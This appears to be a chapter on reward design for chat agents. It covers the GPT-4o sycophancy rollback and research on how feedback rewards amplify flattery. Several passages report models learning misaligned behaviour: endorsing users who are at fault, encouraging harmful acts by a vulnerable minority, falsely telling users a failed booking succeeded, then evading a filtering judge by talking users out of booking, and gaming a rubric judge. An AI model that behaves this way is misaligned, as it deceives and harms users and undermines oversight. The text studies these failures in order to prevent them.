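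Being close to the limit is risky because the limit applies to the scorer's measurements on training prompts. In a separate comparison, Han used a scorer whose average was close to the true rate and set limits of 20%, 10% and 5% on harmful help. The rates on new prompts were 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. The 5% limit produced the safest model, but that model still exceeded the limit. A designer who needs 5% in practice should train with a lower limit and measure the result on new conversations.

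### Matching the method to the aim

Task completion works well as a gate when a program can check the result and the model already succeeds fairly often. For harder tasks, partial credit or an intermediate score for an honest handover gives the model something to learn from. Limits on rates suit requirements that apply across many conversations, such as how often the agent refuses valid requests or gives out compensation.

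Satisfaction is a poor choice for a gate. A low rating from a customer angry about a correct refusal would make a good reply fail, and no rating marks the point at which a reply becomes acceptable. Satisfaction works better as a graded score among replies that have passed the task check, where it can rank A above C without giving credit to B, which failed the check.

Appropriateness needs both a gate and a weighted score. An insult, a false statement or another question about something the customer has declined to discuss is definite enough for a gate, provided that people have measured how often the judge is wrong. Warmth and formality vary by degree and by customer, so they belong in the weighted part of the reward. In the refund example, a gate against insults might stop C if its rebuke is abusive. If the rebuke is only cold, only the graded score for tone would teach the agent to prefer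 A.

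## What goes wrong when the signals are mixed

A combined reward can train the wrong behaviour even when each score in it is reasonable on its own. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

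### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately, combines them into one model, and evaluates that model before launch. In the April update, OpenAI changed how it incorporated user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

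The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could confirm or dispel that impression. It launched the model despite the testers' unease.

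The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI says it compares usage patterns, among other things, in A/B tests, but doesn't say which patterns. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The investigation reports that by April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure at the company. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety results. According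 to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that return visits were part of the training reward. But choosing the version with the highest return rate has much the same effect as adding another score to the reward, except that the choice is made once, between whole models.

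OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss it.

OpenAI is more tentative about the cause than about the events. It states as fact that the update added the thumbs reward, that the A/B results looked good and that it had no sycophancy test. It says only that it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and calls this an early assessment. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI post, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The newspaper reports more firmly that teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. None of the three accounts describes a comparison with the same model trained without the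 thumbs reward, the obvious way to measure how much that reward contributed.

The April changes can't be the whole explanation, either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, so at least part of the fault was already in the late March version that the rollback restored.

### Two small additions

The refund example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Replies A (store credit, kindly explained) and B (a false promise of cash) score the same for appropriateness, so that score can be left out. Task completion has a weight of 0.3 and satisfaction 0.4. The shop adds an engagement score, weighted at 0.3, that predicts whether the customer will come back. A scores 0.3 on engagement and B scores 0.8.

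| Scores in the reward | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Task completion and satisfaction | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Task completion and engagement | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

Satisfaction reduces A's lead of 0.30 by 0.20, and engagement reduces it by 0.15. A stays ahead if only one is added, but falls behind by 0.05 if both are. If two teams test the additions separately, both will report that the agent still prefers the honest reply. The task score and its weight are unchanged, but the task's share of the total weight has fallen from 100% to 30%.

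In a group of two replies, the size of the gap in reward doesn't affect the strength of a GRPO update, so training switches abruptly to favouring the false promise at full strength once B scores even slightly higher. Testing every combination isn't a practical safeguard, because ten optional changes give 1,024 combinations.

Mixing scores is not in itself the mistake, since satisfaction alone would favour B by 0.9 to 0.4 and engagement alone by 0.8 to 0.3. In the table, the task score is enough to offset either one. According to OpenAI's explanation, its primary reward played the same role, and the update went wrong when that restraint became too weak. Rewarding task completion alone would bring back the old problem of rewarding an agent that solves the user's problem but rebukes them.

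Satisfaction and engagement both favour B because the customer believes the promise, so the designer has counted one mistake twice. Averaging the two scores and giving the average a weight of 0.4 would put A ahead again, by 0.44 to 0.34. A gate on task completion would also work, if the shop's records show whether the task was done.

### Scores that agree until training pulls them apart

A careful designer would check the satisfaction score against past conversations before using it, but the check could miss that false promises score higher than successes. Suppose the shop has logs of 1,000 chats. In 800 the agent succeeded, and satisfaction averages 0.7. In 195 it failed and admitted it, with an average of 0.3. In the other 5 it failed and promised the customer something false, with an average of 0.9. Average satisfaction across all 200 failures is 0.315, less than half the figure for successes,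 so the score looks like a good guide to task completion.

Satisfaction is a good guide as long as false promises are rare. Training on satisfaction makes them common, and once false promises have replaced honest failures, failed chats average 0.9 and score higher than successful ones. The goodbyes in Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions spread in a similar way, from a harmless association in ordinary data.

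Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for agreement with a user's false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's replies to a prompt that agree with the belief, and suppose the others correct it. If training finds the best policy under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the share of agreeing replies changes by

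$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing replies, $m_0$ is its average over the correcting replies, and $Z$ is its average over all replies. As before, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model nearly always corrects the user, so training changes such a model little.

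With a strong penalty, whether agreement becomes more common depends on whether agreeing replies have a higher average reward than other replies. As the penalty weakens, the exponential gives more influence to the highest-scoring replies, and a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make agreement more common even if agreeing replies have a lower average reward.

Best-of-N selection samples several replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it can favour agreeing with the user even when the average reward favours correction. In a hypothetical example, 50% of a model's replies correct the user and score 0.6, 45% agree clumsily and score 0.5, and 5% agree charmingly and score 1. The agreeing replies average only 0.55, but best-of-N keeps a charming one whenever the sample includes it.

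| Replies sampled | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the selected reply agrees | 50% | 30% | 23% | 34% | 56% | 81% |

Someone who tested this reward with four samples would conclude that it reduces sycophancy. With 32 samples it produces a flatterer.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The 30–40% figure describes how reward models score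 replies that a model was instructed to write, not how often a released assistant agrees with false beliefs.

They trace the lean toward agreement to people's choices between replies that agree with the user and replies that correct them. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that the lean is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may hold the misconception in the prompt. If so, ratings from thumbs buttons are worse in this respect than ratings from paid annotators, because the person pressing the button always wrote the prompt.

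### Harm to a few users

Even a reward that improves the average conversation can make some conversations much worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and simulated users who gave positive or negative feedback. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most gave positive feedback for sound advice, but a minority, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave positive feedback for encouraging the harmful behavior.

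Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. The other 98% didn't prevent this because the model could use background information in the prompt to tell the two groups apart and treat them differently. In such a case, the rate of harmful replies across all users can rise by at most 2 percentage points, which is easy to miss.

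Williams and colleagues made the vulnerable users recognisable, but real users rarely say that they want to be agreed with. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later tested what happens when they don't. It used RLVER, a training environment that bases the reward on a simulated user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. Some of these users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different shares of such users, from 0 to 50%, then showed it 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The Reddit community had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

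The original model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters, meaning it told them they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left this rate at 34–36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by about 3 or 4 points, depending on which judge did the labelling. Validation-seekers make up 24.6% of RLVER's default mix, so a researcher who used the environment unchanged would get the effect without choosing it.

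The model could not identify which posters wanted validation, so it became more likely to endorse all of them. It distinguished at-fault posters from blameless ones just as well as before, but endorsed more of both. Asking for honesty limited the increase only slightly. Among at-fault posters, endorsement rose by 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request.

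When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the result was closer to that of the earlier study. The model endorsed at least 96% of at-fault posters who wanted validation, and endorsed the others less often than the original model did. So who gets bad advice depends on what information the policy has about its users, and an assistant that remembers past chats has more. OpenAI has found that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, which would fit this account, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

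Both studies used small models and simulated users. To test whether the effect was specific to the emotional reward, Zhang and colleagues replaced that reward with a judge's rating of the whole dialogue that took no account of the user's private goal. About three quarters of the effect remained (13 points instead of 17, comparing a 50% share with none). The judge could still read the users' pleased or displeased replies, so the preference probably reached the reward that way. A satisfaction score therefore already mixes different users' preferences, weighted by the make-up of the user pool, which designers seldom report.

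Rare harms are also hard to find by sampling. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such users.

### Tests with the same blind spot

OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, users' preferences between replies, and usage. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs up, so a good result on that measure mainly confirmed that the training had worked. In the refund example, an A/B test would show B beating A on satisfaction and return visits, and might end before any customer noticed the missing money. Such a test can catch changes that users dislike, but not faults that they enjoy, such as the affirming advice in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

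Judge models have the same weakness when one model both supplies the training reward and grades the trained policy. The replies that earned full marks by claiming to meet the rubric are an example.

Standard benchmarks may not detect manipulative behaviour. Most of the models that Williams and colleagues trained to manipulate users scored about the same as before on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved some scores, but the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting persisted.

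Zhang and colleagues found a similar result two years later. Their Qwen models' scores changed by about 4 points or less on SycophancyEval, which includes tests of whether a model abandons an answer when the user doubts it, while their endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. Another benchmark, ELEPHANT, did not detect the change because its measure of validation counts any warm reply, including replies that tell the poster what they did wrong. A company's model could therefore pass a sycophancy test and still be released with a tendency to endorse users who are at fault.

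### Defences and how well they work

The easiest defence is to report each score alongside the total. In the refund example, moving from A to B raises the total from 0.55 to 0.60 even though task completion falls from 1 to 0. Reflection AI reports separate rates of correct, wrong and declined answers when Beam is asked factual questions, because a single index can't distinguish a model that answers too confidently from one that declines too often.

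The company also compared versions of Beam during development using an overall average in which each category of tests counted equally. This average can hide a loss on safety behind a gain on writing, so the category scores should be reported with it. But separate scores only help with faults that someone measures. OpenAI, for example, had no sycophancy score to publish in April 2025. Zhang and colleagues recommend including users who ask for honesty and reporting results separately for users who are and aren't at fault.

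A second defence is to keep at least one measure out of training. The best evidence for this comes from Williams and colleagues, who trained an agent whose booking tool had failed. Because users couldn't see the error, the agent learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The agent stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel to New York in that weather. Because the judge was part of training, the agent had learned to get around it, and the new behaviour was harder to detect than the lie.

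The held-out measure is usually human judgement. Reflection AI calls fresh human judgements its main defence against a reward that drifts away from what people want, but it also uses them to calibrate the reward, so they are only partly held out. For the refund agent, a better measure might be the share of promised payments that reach customers within two weeks, because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the chat. But a company that uses this measure to pick the best of many versions is optimising it, and should expect it to become less reliable.

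In April 2025, OpenAI already had a held-out human measure, since its expert testers' opinions weren't used as a reward. Some testers noticed a problem, but nobody was required to act on it. OpenAI later committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. These commitments address the lack of any requirement to act, but outsiders can't easily judge whether they work because they don't normally see blocked launches.

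Developers also have to follow the rule under commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. The linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Designers can also subtract a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement on a given prompt:

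$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

The penalty is zero wherever the reward already favours correction, so it doesn't affect training in those cases. Its proposers haven't trained a model with it. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing. Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties on endorsement, and the results differed between runs. One version removed the unwanted endorsement in one run, reduced it in a second and did not reduce it in a third.

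### Forecasting what a reward will amplify

All of these checks come during or after training. Reflection AI found a way to estimate beforehand which habits a reward will spread, borrowing an idea from population genetics. It treats a habit, such as unnecessary formatting, as a trait that some replies have and others lack. Let $p$ be the share of sampled replies with the habit, and let $g$ be how far their rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. The log-odds $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ then change during training at a rate of about

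$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\,k\,g\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $k$ is a constant that the company fitted on one completed run and reused for others. A habit with a positive $g$ spreads, one with a negative $g$ dies out, and one with a $g$ near zero stays as common as it was. Scoring a few dozen groups of replies before training is enough to estimate both $p$ and $g$.

This could have exposed the problem with the refund reward. If other differences between replies give the totals a standard deviation of about 0.1, the false promise has a $g$ of about −1 when the reward combines task completion and satisfaction, −1.5 when it combines task completion and engagement, and +0.5 when it combines all three. The designer can calculate these values by rescoring the same sample of replies under each combination, without training a model for each.

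Growth in the equation depends on $p(1-p)$, so for the same $g$, the log-odds of a habit found in 1% of replies rise about 25 times more slowly than those of a habit found in half. This may be why short trial runs can be misleading, since a trial might end before the habit becomes noticeable.

Reflection AI tested a version of the equation for rewards, in which a reward rises in proportion to the remaining spread of scores within the groups. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for the simplest alternative, which uses only the best result the model can reach in several attempts. With the same constant, the equation for habits predicted whether particular misbehaviours would increase or decrease under different rewards. The company used it to choose filters and reward changes that reduced formulaic structure and needless formatting.

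The 0.79 applies to gains in reward, so it doesn't show how accurately the method would forecast sycophancy. A designer also has to think of the habit first and have a grader that recognises it, and $g$ can't be measured for a habit that never appears in the sample. The value of $g$ can also change. In the best-of-N example, a forecast from average scores would have predicted a decline in agreement, which would have been right only up to a point.

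### Sycophancy in newer models

The laboratories report progress since 2025. A published fact-check, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), records Anthropic's figure that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1 on the Petri evaluation set. In its 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6 but has a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. Models can also disagree too much, and a reward that simply penalises agreement would encourage this.

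GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, and OpenAI lists less sycophancy among its advances. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI published mental-health tests run at the model's lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use. It also published its first tests specific to users under 18.

These figures come from each company's own tests and can't be compared with one another. A 70–85% drop also depends on how sycophantic the older model was. Results from outside the large laboratories are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues examined six publicly released models that other researchers had trained for empathy. Five were more likely than their starting models to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. In one, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. The empathy-trained models differ from their starting models in several ways, so the reward may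 not be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it.

Some users prefer the old behaviour. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day (Fortune, 2026). Many of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold. If a reward included their ratings and return visits, these would count against the newer model.
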